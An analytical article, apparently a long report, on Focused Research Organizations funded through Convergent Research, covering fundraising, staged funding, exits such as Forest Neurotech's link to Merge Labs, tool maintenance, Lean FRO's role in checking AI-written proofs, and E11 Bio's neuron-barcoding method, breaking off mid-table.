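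### Why so few FROs start

Convergent had received more than 300 proposals by March 2023, according to Schmidt Futures, but had money for only four FROs. Many of the 300 were probably early or unsuitable ideas, but raising money is also slow because Convergent must find donors for each project separately. It usually looks for a main donor who will give at least $10 million, and then for others to give the rest.

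Convergent tries to raise as much of an FRO's budget as possible before the FRO starts. Founders leave secure jobs, and they have to sign leases, order equipment and hire people who may also be giving up good positions. If the money runs out in the third year, the team may break up before it finishes the tool. A team that has to raise money halfway through may also start choosing work to impress the next donor. Marblestone and Gamick say that finding extra money partway through is especially hard for an FRO because it moves so fast.

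An FRO's fixed term makes it easier to ask a donor for a large gift. Marblestone told the Hertz Foundation that funding an FRO is a smaller commitment than endowing an institute, which is supposed to last forever.

Convergent's accounts are consistent with early commitments of this kind. In 2023 it recorded $100.2 million in revenue and spent $30.2 million. Intellispect's *Convergent Research Inc*, which details that year's filing, lists $39.4 million that donors and other funders had promised but not yet paid. Donors had also restricted the use of $66.3 million of Convergent's $74.6 million in net assets, leaving about $8.3 million unrestricted, much less than a typical FRO costs. If a team ran short, Convergent could not simply take money from another project.

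#### Starting small

Marblestone and Gamick want new kinds of funding that would give a team just enough money to tackle its first technical challenges. Convergent would then know whether a full-sized FRO was practical. It already accepts gifts of $1 million or more that let founders work full time on testing the riskiest parts of an idea while they write their proposal.

In a simple example, again with invented numbers, a donor has $120 million and each FRO costs $40 million. Only one idea in three is technically sound, and a team can find out whether its idea is sound by spending the first $10 million.

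| | Whole cost set aside at the start | Money in two stages |
|---|---|---|
| FROs started | 3 | 6 |
| Cost of the first stage | $30 million | $60 million |
| Left for the second stage | $90 million | $60 million |
| Sound projects expected | 1 | 2 |

In the first column, the donor expects two projects to fail and could then use the $60 million left over from them to start others. The main gain from staging is therefore time, because the donor tests six ideas at once instead of waiting for the first three results. If every idea were sound, staging would do harm, because after paying for six first stages the donor could afford to finish only two projects instead of three.

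Staging also brings back the danger that full funding was meant to remove. In this example, there is about a one-in-three chance that more than two of the six projects pass. If that happened, the donor could not pay for all of them, and a successful team might have to close. Some scientists would refuse to leave a permanent post for a job with perhaps a year of guaranteed funding. Founders would also be tempted to choose an easy first test.

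Staging therefore suits projects in which a few people, or an outside laboratory under contract, could run a cheap and decisive early test. It suits a project like E11 Bio's less well if the main risk is that the parts will not work together, because the team would have to build most of them to find out. In either case, donors would need to agree in advance on who pays for the second stage if the first succeeds.

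Convergent is trying to build relationships with donors who might support several of its FROs over time, which would make such promises easier to arrange. Rodriques thinks governments could help more. He told FAS that the current search for donors is "somewhat ad hoc", and he would like federal agencies to run open calls with money already set aside for the winners.

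## What happens when the money ends

Rodriques and Marblestone gave FROs an end date to guard against drift and ageing. A team can drift by agreeing to reasonable requests. If it builds a good microscope, users may ask for a slightly different model and then for help with their images, until the team is running a general support service. As an institute ages, its managers have jobs and buildings to protect, so they may keep a project going after the reason for it has gone.

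A deadline also makes the team plan how other people will get the tool, which a permanent institute can keep putting off. Rodriques and Marblestone wanted a closing FRO to bring together everyone with an interest in its results, license its inventions or release them publicly, and support its departing staff. They expected some FROs to lead to new companies or larger public projects. Others might need a facility to host and maintain their datasets and tools.

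The 2020 memo allowed renewal only in rare cases, but Rodriques later told FAS that an organization's form has to follow from its mission. The two views are compatible at the start of a project, because a team can agree to a seven-year term and still have a deadline. They conflict in the final year if the tool is unfinished. Under the memo's rule, the team would have to prove that an extension would do as much good as the original money. If the only question is whether the mission needs more time, a team can nearly always answer yes. A funder could avoid much of this argument by agreeing with the team in advance on which results would justify an extension.

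A strict deadline also has drawbacks. Closing an FRO breaks up a full-time engineering team just when its members have learned to work together. Staff may also start looking for other jobs in the last year, when new users need the most help.

### A nonprofit, a public body or a company

Marblestone and Gamick urge FROs to plan from the start for a long-term future as a permanent nonprofit (which they call ".org"), a state-supported public good (".gov"), a company (".com"), or something in between. Each option affects users and staff differently.

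| Exit | Open access | Upkeep | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | Easiest to protect, since no investor needs a return | Depends on donations, grants or fees that the team must keep raising | The team can stay together |
| Public body | Usually open, on terms the agency sets | Comes from a public budget, which politicians can cut | Some may have to accept government pay and rules |
| Company | Depends on the licence and the prices | Comes from customers, for as long as the product pays | The team can stay together and may receive shares |

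Some tools don't need a new organization. If a larger project adopts E11 Bio's brain-mapping system, for example, that project can pay for the equipment. Lean has spread mostly because mathematicians chose to adopt it.

To prepare for the exit, each FRO recruits an "impact committee" of experts who advise the team and introduce it to possible users and partners. Marblestone and Gamick compare this with ARPA-E and ARPA-H, the US government's advanced research agencies for energy and health, which employ staff to help move inventions into use. They expect an FRO only to point towards a new way of doing experiments or building technology, not to bring its technology into mainstream use before the money ends. Whoever takes over may therefore have to do much of the work of spreading the tool.

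### What has happened to the FROs so far

Marblestone and Gamick wrote in autumn 2025 that they were seeing the first wave of transitions, but did not name the FROs involved. In April 2026, Convergent Research's online list included all ten American FROs without marking any as independent or finished. The table therefore draws on separate announcements and news reports.

| FRO | What happened | When | Money |
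|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivarium | Began a new three-year project | April 2025 | $10 million from the Wellcome Trust |
| [C]Worthy | Described itself as an independent nonprofit | June 2026 | Philanthropy and federal grants |
| Forest Neurotech | Two founders announced a company, Merge Labs | January 2026 | $252 million from investors |
| Forest Neurotech | Reportedly became Arbor Neuroscience, with a new chief executive | September 2026 | None reported |
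| Forest Neurotech | The third founder launched a company, Bridge Neurotech | October 2026 | $13.5 million from investors |
| Rejuvenome | Unknown | Launched in October 2021 | $70 million announced |

No Convergent FRO appears to have announced that it has closed.

Cultivarium started in 2021, and its Wellcome project should keep it going until about 2028, the upper end of Convergent's three-to-seven-year range. The money is for tools to study fungi and archaea (single-celled organisms that look like bacteria but belong to a separate branch of life), so it is closer to funding a second project than extending the first. This could be a step towards the drift that deadlines are supposed to prevent. But Wellcome was already spending more than £50 million on fungal research and had its own reasons to want the tools, which is better evidence of demand than a team's opinion of its own work.

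[C]Worthy is probably one of the FROs Marblestone meant when he told FAS that a few had become new nonprofits. Its co-founder Karspeck (2026), in *Framing a discussion about AI use in CDR* (carbon dioxide removal), called it an independent nonprofit funded by philanthropy and competitive federal grants. In November 2025, [C]Worthy announced several years of support for its open-source tools from ORCA and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. It still calls itself an FRO on its website, so the change seems to be mainly in who governs it and raises its money.

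#### Forest Neurotech and Merge Labs

Forest Neurotech launched in October 2023 to develop ultrasound devices that read and stimulate the brain. The Los Angeles Business Journal reported that Eric Schmidt had donated $14 million. In a 2024 announcement on Business Wire, Forest promised to share its tools, research and discoveries with other scientists.

On 15 January 2026, Merge Labs announced that it had raised $252 million to connect brains and computers, according to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). The investors included OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded Merge in a personal capacity. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* also lists as co-founders Forest's founders Sumner Norman and Tyson Aflalo and California Institute of Technology professor Mikhail Shapiro.

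Forest's people therefore went to Merge, but it is less clear how much of Forest's technology did. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) traces the company to an internal project at Forest. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, based on interviews with the founders, gives more credit to Caltech. Merge wants to combine ultrasound with proteins that make neurons' activity easier to detect, and much of its early technology came from Shapiro's laboratory. Norman began thinking about a company while at Forest, as his confidence in ultrasound grew. Neither article mentions a licence for Forest's inventions or says whether Forest or Convergent received shares.

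Forest's third founder, Will Biederman, had been its chief technology officer and led work on its miniature ultrasound imager. In 2026 he started Bridge Neurotech to read brain activity through the skull with a wearable device (Constantin, 2026, *The pieces are finally in place*). Bridge will compete with Merge.

Forest itself seems to have survived. According to Inside BCI's *Arbor Neuroscience CEO Philip Sabes tells Shanghai BCI symposium* (2026), it renamed itself Arbor Neuroscience in September 2026 and appointed Philip Sabes, a founding scientist of the brain-implant company Neuralink, to run it. Inside BCI, a small trade news site, calls Arbor a company but does not report any change in Arbor's nonprofit status.

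By Convergent's standards, companies like these are a success. Gamick told the National Academies that major spinoff companies were one of the "impact exits" she hoped for, along with widely used open-source products and adoption by large public science programmes. Merge raised 18 times Schmidt's donation, an amount equal to more than 60% of what Convergent has secured for all its FROs since 2021.

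The size of that investment also raises the question of whether investors would have paid for the work from the start. Core Memory's interviewer had been hearing about Altman's search for a new kind of brain interface for at least three years, so at least one wealthy backer was interested before Forest launched. But Altman's partners said they had consulted many scientists and found no approach they thought was right. Forest's work may have helped change their minds about ultrasound. The interviewer introduced Norman to Altman around September 2024, less than a year after the launch, so the donated money may have brought forward a company that would have started anyway.

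#### The missing Rejuvenome

Some older biographical notes list Rejuvenome among the first FROs. The Buck Institute, a centre for research on ageing, announced the $70 million project with the Astera Institute, a private science funder, in October 2021. Researchers would test treatments that might slow ageing, alone and in combination, in genetically diverse mice, then publish the results as an open dataset.

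Convergent Research's *Announcing our new collaboration with ARIA as an Activation Partner* (2025) lists seven public projects. Rejuvenome is not among them, probably because it was Astera's project, as *$70 Million Rejuvenome Initiative Launches* describes it. Its absence is therefore not a sign that it failed.

There appears to be no public account of how Rejuvenome ended or whether it is still running. Laboratory mice usually live two to three years, so its first lifespan studies have had time to finish. Its announced budget was larger than the $20–50 million that Convergent usually looks for. Without knowing its outcome, nobody can say how often early FROs delivered what they promised.

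### Who maintains the tool?

The main objection to a fixed term is that tools need repairs, support and updates after their makers leave, and often nobody has the money to provide them. This problem is more serious for some kinds of tools than for others.

A finished dataset, such as EvE Bio's map of drugs and their targets, is cheap to store in a public archive. Sound measurements made in 2026 will still be sound in 2036, so scientists can keep using the map, although it will become less complete as new drugs appear.

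Software can stop working even if nobody edits it, because the operating systems and other programs it depends on keep changing. Users also find bugs and ask for new features, and someone has to decide which changes to accept. Lean needs this maintenance, and its team has been planning for the years after its first term. [C]Worthy has less of this work to do because CarbonPlan, an established climate data nonprofit, helps package and distribute its models.

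Instruments are harder still, because parts wear out and suppliers can raise prices or drop a product. Forest agreed to pay Butterfly Network, which makes ultrasound devices on chips, $20 million over five years, according to AuntMinnie's *Butterfly Network enters agreement with Forest Neurotech*. The total covers licences, chips, services and milestone payments. The partnership saved Forest months of work, but it means that a laboratory would need a supply of chips as well as the published designs to copy Forest's device.

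Other people's research can come to depend on such a device. The University of Plymouth's *Next-generation brain-machine interface for whole-brain input/output* describes a £6.5 million study with ARIA funding that runs from 2025 to 2028. It lists Norman and Aflalo of Forest as partners. Both men have since co-founded Merge, but if the study relies on Forest's equipment, someone will have to support that equipment until 2028.

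The free tool from the earlier model shows how much can depend on upkeep. It cost $40 million to build and was worth $20 million a year to its users for ten years. Suppose that it needs $2 million a year in maintenance, and that without maintenance its yearly value halves every year. (These numbers are also invented.)

| Over ten years | With upkeep | Without upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to users | $200 million | $40 million |
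| Cost of building | $40 million | $40 million |
| Cost of upkeep | $20 million | $0 |
| Net gain | $140 million | $0 |

Without upkeep, the project only breaks even. Spending $20 million on maintenance adds $160 million in value, but no single user has much reason to pay, because everyone can use the maintained tool for free whether or not they contributed. Upkeep is therefore a public good too, and universities and companies may not maintain the tool because of the same incentives that kept them from building it.

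Gamick, of Convergent, separates the technical risk from the risk that a tool will fail to win support after the term, and she told the National Academies that not every funder will have a programme for this kind of work. Convergent responds mostly by planning early, through impact committees and partnerships. Planning can find a willing funder only if one exists. The maintenance facilities that Rodriques and Marblestone suggested would address the problem more directly if a government paid for them.

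Maintaining a tool usually costs much less than building it. In the example, a company that sold support and captured 10% of the tool's worth would earn $2 million a year, which would just cover upkeep and leave nothing to repay the $40 million cost of construction. If it captured 15%, it would have $1 million a year left over after upkeep. So once donors have paid for construction, a small business or a nonprofit that charges fees may be able to keep a tool going even though no investor would have built it.

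If fees don't cover maintenance, a donor could set aside money for it at the start. Paying $2 million a year forever would take a $50 million endowment with 4% spent each year, and that is more than the tool cost to build. Ten years of maintenance would cost at most $20 million, and by then a better tool may have replaced this one.

Defenders of a strict deadline could add that some tools should be abandoned. If no user or funder will pay a twentieth of a tool's construction cost each year, perhaps it was not worth much. This argument is fair for tools used mainly by drug companies, but less so for those used by academic laboratories, which may rely on a tool every day and still have no grant that covers its repair.

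### When a company takes over donated work

A startup that takes over an FRO's tool will face the same investor pressure that Convergent Research cites as a reason to set up FROs. It could charge academics more than they can afford, keep its improvements secret, or drop the research version to focus on a medical product, and donors would then have paid for the riskiest years of a private business.

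The prospect of starting a company could also affect an FRO before its term ends, because founders who hope to attract investors have a reason to favour work that investors will like over writing manuals and supporting other laboratories. The published accounts of Merge and Bridge do not suggest that Forest's founders did this, but a funder would find such a shift hard to detect.

Convergent's promise of free research use for academics and nonprofits is a partial safeguard, and anything the FRO has already published stays public. But the right to use an invention does not give researchers a working device, and the promise does not cover a company's later inventions or its founders' know-how. It probably would not cover the proteins that Merge is developing.

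Another reply is that some technologies cannot reach most people without a company. A brain interface needs clinical trials and factories, and few donors would give $252 million to a single project. If the choice is between a commercial device and a promising prototype that is never developed further, patients are better off with the device. Competition can also help keep prices down, and Merge has a competitor in Bridge, which is licensing its ultrasound chips from Butterfly, the same supplier that Forest used.

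These replies are strongest when the FRO licenses its inventions to more than one company and a nonprofit continues to serve researchers. A donor could make both a condition of the original gift, and also require that a share of any licence income go towards upkeep. For Forest, the test will be whether a neuroscientist outside Merge, Bridge and Arbor can get a working device, or the designs and chips to build one, at a price an ordinary research grant can cover.

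## Lean: the FRO whose tool AI systems now use

Lean mechanically checks whether each step of a proof follows from the ones before, which is part of what a mathematician does when refereeing a proof. AI models now write proofs far longer than anyone can read, and AI companies rely on Lean to show that these proofs are correct.

### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean user writes a mathematical statement as a type and a proof as a term of that type. Ordinary programming languages use types to prevent mistakes such as adding a number to a name. The number 7 has the type "natural number." In Lean, "3 is odd" is also a type, and its terms are the proofs that 3 is odd.

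The talk *Lean: Machine-Checked Mathematics and Verified Programming* uses this example. A number n is odd if there is a whole number k for which n = 2k + 1. A proof that 3 is odd therefore needs a value of k and a proof that the equation holds:

```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

example : odd 3 := ⟨1, by decide⟩
```

The first line defines "odd". In the second line, the statement is to the left of `:=` and the proof is to the right. The proof gives k = 1, and `by decide` makes Lean check that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1. If the user writes 2 instead of 1, Lean rejects the proof, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5.

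A proof about all odd numbers is a function. The function that proves the square of an odd number is odd takes the k for which n = 2k + 1 and returns the corresponding value for n². Since (2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, it returns 2k² + 2k. For n = 7, k is 3 and the function returns 24, since 49 = 2 × 24 + 1.

People usually write long proofs using tactics, which are commands that build the term for them. In the talk's version of the odd-square proof, a tactic called `grind` does the algebra at the end. Tactics are complicated programs and may have bugs, but a much smaller program, the kernel, checks the finished term against the statement. If a bug produces an incorrect term, the kernel rejects it.

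The kernel applies the same rules to a term from an AI model as to any other. A reader does not have to follow the model's reasoning or trust the company that trained it, and it does not matter if the model failed a thousand times before producing a term that passes.

### What the kernel cannot settle

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, listed four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his Xena blog:

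1. Does the Lean statement match the theorem in ordinary mathematical language?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that exact statement?
4. Does the proof rely on a bug in the kernel?

A person usually has to answer the first question. Buzzard gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. It looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

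Longer statements are much harder to check. In 2026 the startup Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of code define the terms in the statement, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. A paper's Lean code can also differ from the paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Of the 290 results with Lean code, Buzzard found about 38 whose code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

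The fourth question became urgent in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof, which he made with AI help, exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. The Lean team pushed a fix an hour after his report, according to the team's account, which skybrian quoted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

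Lean users can also export a proof and run it through separate checkers written by other people. A bug in one checker is unlikely to be in the others, but this is not a complete defence. Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* (2026) notes that the checker nanoda did not have the July bug, but Kumar showed how a single proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and a different one in nanoda.

The better solution is a checker that has been proved never to accept a false theorem. Joachim Breitner, an engineer at Lean FRO, built one called con-leche in the second half of 2026. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to.

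### From Microsoft Research to an FRO

Leonardo de Moura designed the first version of Lean to prove that computer code was correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). He persuaded Microsoft to make it open source. By 2015 it had a few academic users, including Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University and his visiting student Sebastian Ullrich. For several years afterwards, de Moura and Ullrich were the only people adding code to Lean itself, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

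Mathematicians did most of their work in Mathlib, a separate library that Johannes Hölzl and Mario Carneiro, one of Avigad's graduate students, started in 2017 from parts of Lean's core library. Once someone proves a theorem in Mathlib, later users don't have to prove it again. According to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines of code, from more than 700 contributors.

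In autumn 2021 the billionaire Charles Hoskinson gave Carnegie Mellon $20 million for a centre focused on Lean, led by Avigad. A week later, Convergent asked de Moura and Ullrich whether they would turn Lean into a new kind of nonprofit. They founded Lean FRO in July 2023, the same month volunteers finished moving Mathlib from Lean 3 to Lean 4.

De Moura told the Simons Foundation that before the FRO, Lean was a research project about which he and Ullrich, then a graduate student, were writing papers. As the community grew, people began to expect a finished product. The first goals Ullrich presented in *The Lean Focused Research Organization* included fixing error messages that appeared in the wrong place and removing the need to type commands in a terminal. This work would help thousands of users, but a student could not write a thesis about it.

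A company could have hired the engineers, and Microsoft had supported Lean in its early years. But Lean is free, so its owner could not charge the people who benefited from a better version. Lean also had almost no potential customers in 2023. The first startup based on it, Harmonic, launched in June 2024, according to the timeline on Lean FRO's website.

### Money, staff and yearly plans

The Simons Foundation reports that Simons Foundation International gave $5 million towards the launch. The Sloan Foundation granted nearly $2 million and Alex Gerko gave $5 million in 2025, bringing the gifts of known size to about $12 million. Harmonic donated in February 2026 and Amazon in July. Lean FRO's timeline doesn't list either amount, but it describes Amazon's donation as the largest in the organization's history. Amazon must therefore have given more than $5 million, so the total is at least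 about $17 million, not counting gifts from Harmonic, Richard Merkin or Founders Pledge.

This may still be less than $20 million, the low end of Convergent's usual range. Lean FRO needs no laboratory, and its team is of ordinary size. It has reported 19 members, 25 releases and more than 7,000 merged changes to its main code. If $17 million were the whole budget for five years, that would be about $180,000 per member per year, roughly half the figure for a typical FRO.

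Unusually, De Moura leads the FRO as chief architect while also working as a senior principal applied scientist at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Under the original memo's proposal, core staff would work for an FRO full time.

Lean FRO's later plans and reports show what happened to the main promises in its yearly plans.

| Promise | Planned for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
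| Reservoir, a registry of Lean packages | Year 1 (to July 2024) | Launched in Year 1 |
| A complete reference manual | Year 2 (to July 2025) | Available by October 2025 |
| `grind`, for automatic proof steps | Year 2 | Released in August 2025 |
| A new compiler | Year 2, if time allowed | Released in August 2025 |
| A module system, for faster builds | Year 2 | Released by the end of 2025 |
| A release candidate for standard library 1.0 | Year 3 (to July 2026) | Unfinished in September 2026 |
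| A code formatter | Year 3 | Moved to Year 4 |
| Faster memory handling in compiled programs | Year 3 | Work to start in early 2027 |

Lean FRO made its second-year promises in its plan for 2024–25 and kept them within a few months. Lean FRO (2025) called the August release the "culmination" of that plan. In *Report from the FRO* (2025), Breitner listed the manual and the module system among the past year's work. In *The State of Lean*, de Moura reported that Lean made 12 releases in 2025 and that its editor now suggested completions 3.5 times faster.

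The third year went less well. Lean FRO had planned to make the standard library a stable foundation by July 2026, and de Moura's slides described it as on track for that summer. Lean FRO's plan for September 2026 aims only to bring some of the library's basic modules "close to stabilization". It gives no reason for the delay. The kernel bugs of that summer probably took up some time, and the team was also running three AI projects that the third-year plan did not mention. The standard library is the kind of unglamorous work that donors set up the FRO to do, so this delay matters more than a late research prototype would.

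Lean's use has still grown quickly. In June 2026, Lean FRO (2026) counted more than 250,000 installations of its code-editor plug-in and over 9,000 public software projects that depend on Lean. Some of these projects are in industry, including at AWS, which uses Lean to verify Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what.

### How AI companies came to depend on Lean

AI developers can use a proof checker such as Lean to show outsiders that a result is right. They can also use it in training, because Lean checks whether each attempt is correct without a human grader.

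The first prominent result came in July 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean and Mathlib to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Harmonic's system, also using Lean, reached gold a year later. Other startups followed, and in June 2026 Pramaana Labs announced $27 million in funding from Khosla Ventures to verify work in Lean.

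By then AI could also translate existing proofs into Lean very quickly. Hales compares this speed with the work people did to formally prove the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. That proof took about 20 years of combined work and filled about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that an AI model had produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof was 13 million lines long and took 11 days.

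Three new results in November 2026 went through Lean.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with the AI model Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published only the Lean code, about 17 million lines.

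**VP ≠ VNP.** Leslie Valiant posed this algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem in 1979. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that some simply defined polynomials cannot be computed efficiently using only additions and multiplications. One is the permanent, a close relative of the determinant of a matrix. Both proofs came with Lean versions, as Scott Aaronson (2026) noted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Anthropic's Lean version has about 73,000 lines, according to Faisal (2026) in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. Zhang Jiaxin (2026) reported in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (*Science and Technology Daily*, China) that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps.

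**The polynomial Hirsch conjecture.** A day later, OpenAI released a disproof of the conjecture that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a polyhedron, even in many dimensions. Lean verified the disproof. Sophie Huiberts (2026) wrote about it in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* and Gil Kalai (2026) in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*.

The Riemann proof was the hardest test of the checking system, because there was no paper for referees to read. Volunteers followed Buzzard's four questions and finished checking the proof in about a day, as the Lean and Mathlib communities describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Two separate tools confirmed that the final theorem matched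 Mathlib's statement exactly. Lean's kernel, con-leche and several checkers written by outside programmers then accepted the proof.

### How much credit does the FRO deserve?

De Moura released the first version of Lean in 2014 and began work on the fourth in 2018. Lean FRO issued the official version 4.0 in September 2023, two months after it started. MIT's article on FROs is therefore right only in a narrow sense when it credits Lean FRO with releasing the language that DeepMind used at the Olympiad.

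Most of the mathematics came from other people too. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says Mathlib is the main reason he uses Lean. Mathlib is also the only library the Riemann proof builds on directly. Its volunteers had moved it to the new version of Lean before the FRO had hired most of its staff, and by 2023 their community already had thousands of members.

The FRO mainly made Lean faster, more stable and easier to use. It added the new compiler, the module system, the manual, the package registry and tactics such as `grind`. It also employs people who can respond when something goes wrong, which is harder to list as a deliverable. Breitner began the work that led to con-leche while on leave and without an assignment from the FRO, but he knew the kernel well because maintaining Lean was his job.

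Without the FRO, AI companies in 2026 would clearly have paid for some of this work. Amazon gave the FRO its largest donation and employs the FRO's chief architect, and startups had raised far more than the FRO costs. Companies with billions of dollars at stake would not have let a slow compiler or a faulty kernel delay them for long.

They would have been much less likely to pay in 2023. Harmonic did not yet exist in its present form, and Lean FRO's timeline records no gift from an AI company before February 2026. DeepMind was relying on Lean by 2024, but Lean FRO does not name Google among its donors. This fits the public-good argument that a company won't pay for a tool it can use for free. A company that did pay might also have fixed only the parts it needed, or kept its improvements private.

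Hoskinson's $20 million is a stronger objection, because it shows that a donor would support Lean without an FRO. Carnegie Mellon might have used some of that money to hire engineers for Lean's core. A university centre with an unusually flexible budget could have done at least part of the FRO's work, despite the usual academic incentives.

AI developers could also have chosen another proof checker. Hales reports that in January 2026 Josef Urban spent two weeks using AI to translate large parts of a topology textbook, about 130,000 lines, into a system based on set theory instead of Lean's type theory. If Lean had stayed slow and unreliable, AI developers might have moved to a competitor and lost little more than the time needed to rebuild Mathlib there.

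On this evidence, the FRO probably brought Lean's engineering forward by two or three years. The timing was valuable because AI developers were choosing their tools in those years, and a single shared library helps everyone. This is a much smaller claim than saying the FRO made the November results possible.

Some of this could be measured by taking the AI-written proofs published in 2026, switching off `grind` and the other tactics that the FRO added, and counting how many proofs fail. The count might be high, because Lean FRO says that AI-written proofs are becoming a major source of these tactics' use. Someone could also adapt a large proof to run on both the mid-2023 version of Lean and the current one, and compare the time and memory each version needs. The difference matters for the largest proofs. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, and Anthropic had to lend him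 a machine with 96 processor cores.

Both tests would show how much better the tool has become, but not whether others would have improved it anyway. The best evidence on that question would be in the AI companies' own records. The FRO deserves less credit if engineers at DeepMind or Harmonic wrote in 2023 that they would fix Lean themselves if nobody else did, and more credit if they chose Lean because a paid team had just taken it on. Older proof checkers such as Isabelle and Rocq offer another comparison. If AI companies have paid for a lot of general engineering on those systems, they would probably have done the same for Lean.

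### The Lean Foundation

The FRO has to support itself by August 2028, when it is due to disband and become the Lean Foundation. It is following the example of the foundations behind the Rust programming language and the Linux operating system, which get much of their money from companies that depend on the software. Lean now has corporate users too, including AWS, Google and Microsoft.

The companies should be able to afford this. If the foundation kept 19 people at a hypothetical $250,000 each, it would need $4.75 million a year, or $475,000 from each of ten companies. Each company would still prefer that the other nine pay. Mathlib's upkeep is a separate expense, which Gerko has covered for now with another $5 million for the Mathlib Initiative.

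A foundation that depends on AI companies' dues would also maintain the program that certifies their proofs. A member might press for speed over caution, or for features that suit its own models. The outside checkers are the best protection, since anyone can write one and run it on a published proof. Breitner counts 36 in a public comparison. By February 2027, Lean FRO plans to let users recheck their work with a single command that runs the outside checkers it ships.

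The founders also have to decide how much the foundation should do. Lean FRO's three AI projects are Tau Ceti, a library of mathematics that AI agents write and review; Hex, a set of algebra programs with proofs that they work; and Palomar, a public registry of results that Lean has checked. Palomar records the exact statement of each theorem, which helps with the first of Buzzard's questions. Tau Ceti and Hex are closer to new research, which AI companies have their own reasons to fund, so the foundation could leave those two projects to the companies and have its engineers work on the standard library.

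## Results in biology, brain science and ocean carbon

Lean has so many users that outsiders can easily see its progress. The FROs in biology, brain science and climate are harder to judge, and most of the evidence about them comes from papers, preprints and datasets. Four have published enough to examine in detail: E11 Bio, the Parallel Squared Technology Institute, EvE Bio and [C]Worthy.

### E11 Bio: a barcode for each neuron

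To map a brain's wiring, researchers usually cut the tissue into ultra-thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and use software to trace each neuron from one image to the next. The software sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or merges two into one, and people have to correct these errors. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024), from E11, estimates that this proofreading makes up more than 95% of the cost of mapping a mouse brain. Payne adapted the figures from a Wellcome Trust report, which puts the cost of proofreading at $7–21 billion.

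E11's method, PRISM, labels each neuron with a random combination of proteins. A preprint by Park, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context*, describes the steps:

1. The team injects a mixture of viruses into a mouse's brain. Each virus carries the gene for one of 18 proteins, which are all the same fluorescent protein with a different short tag attached. Several viruses infect each neuron at random, and the resulting set of tags is its barcode. The proteins spread into the neuron's thinnest branches.
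2. The team slices the brain and embeds it in a gel that swells to five times its original width. A light microscope can then pick out details tens of nanometres across.
3. Antibodies light up a few tags at a time. The team photographs the sample, strips off the antibodies with heat and starts again with the next few tags.
4. Software traces each neuron using its shape and barcode together. A second program then joins broken pieces that lie close together and have similar barcodes.

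The pilot covered about 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus, a region involved in memory. That is roughly one 50,000th of a mouse brain. After 12 rounds of imaging, the team had detected all 18 tags and five proteins that mark synapses, the contacts between neurons. Of the 298 cell bodies in the sample, 146 had at least one tag, and 120 of those had a unique barcode.

#### How distinct are the barcodes?

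Eighteen tags allow 2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143 barcodes, but some are much more common than others. The average labelled neuron had only about four tags. In the pilot, eight barcodes each belonged to two cells, two belonged to three cells and one belonged to four. That makes 20 matching pairs (8 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 6) out of 10,585 possible pairs of labelled cells, or about 1 in 530.

At that rate, a neuron with 200 labelled neighbours has about a 31% chance of sharing its barcode with at least one of them. If all barcodes were equally common, the chance would be under 0.1%. Most of the matches involved cells with a single tag, so getting more viruses into each neuron should make matches much rarer.

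Park and colleagues calculate that PRISM provides over 750 times as many labels as earlier multicolour methods. A more useful comparison for tracing comes from their simulations, where half the neurons in a group of about 5,000 would have a unique barcode, whereas a seven-colour method reaches that point at about 80 neurons. By this measure, PRISM is 64 times better.

#### How far can the software trace?

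Park and colleagues compared the software's tracings with those people made by hand. They first gave the software either a single colour or the full barcodes. Then they used a smaller region to test the program that joins broken pieces.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adding barcodes: distance traced before an error, as a share of the maximum | 0.046 | 0.18 |
| Adding barcodes: corrections still needed | 1,466 | 690 |
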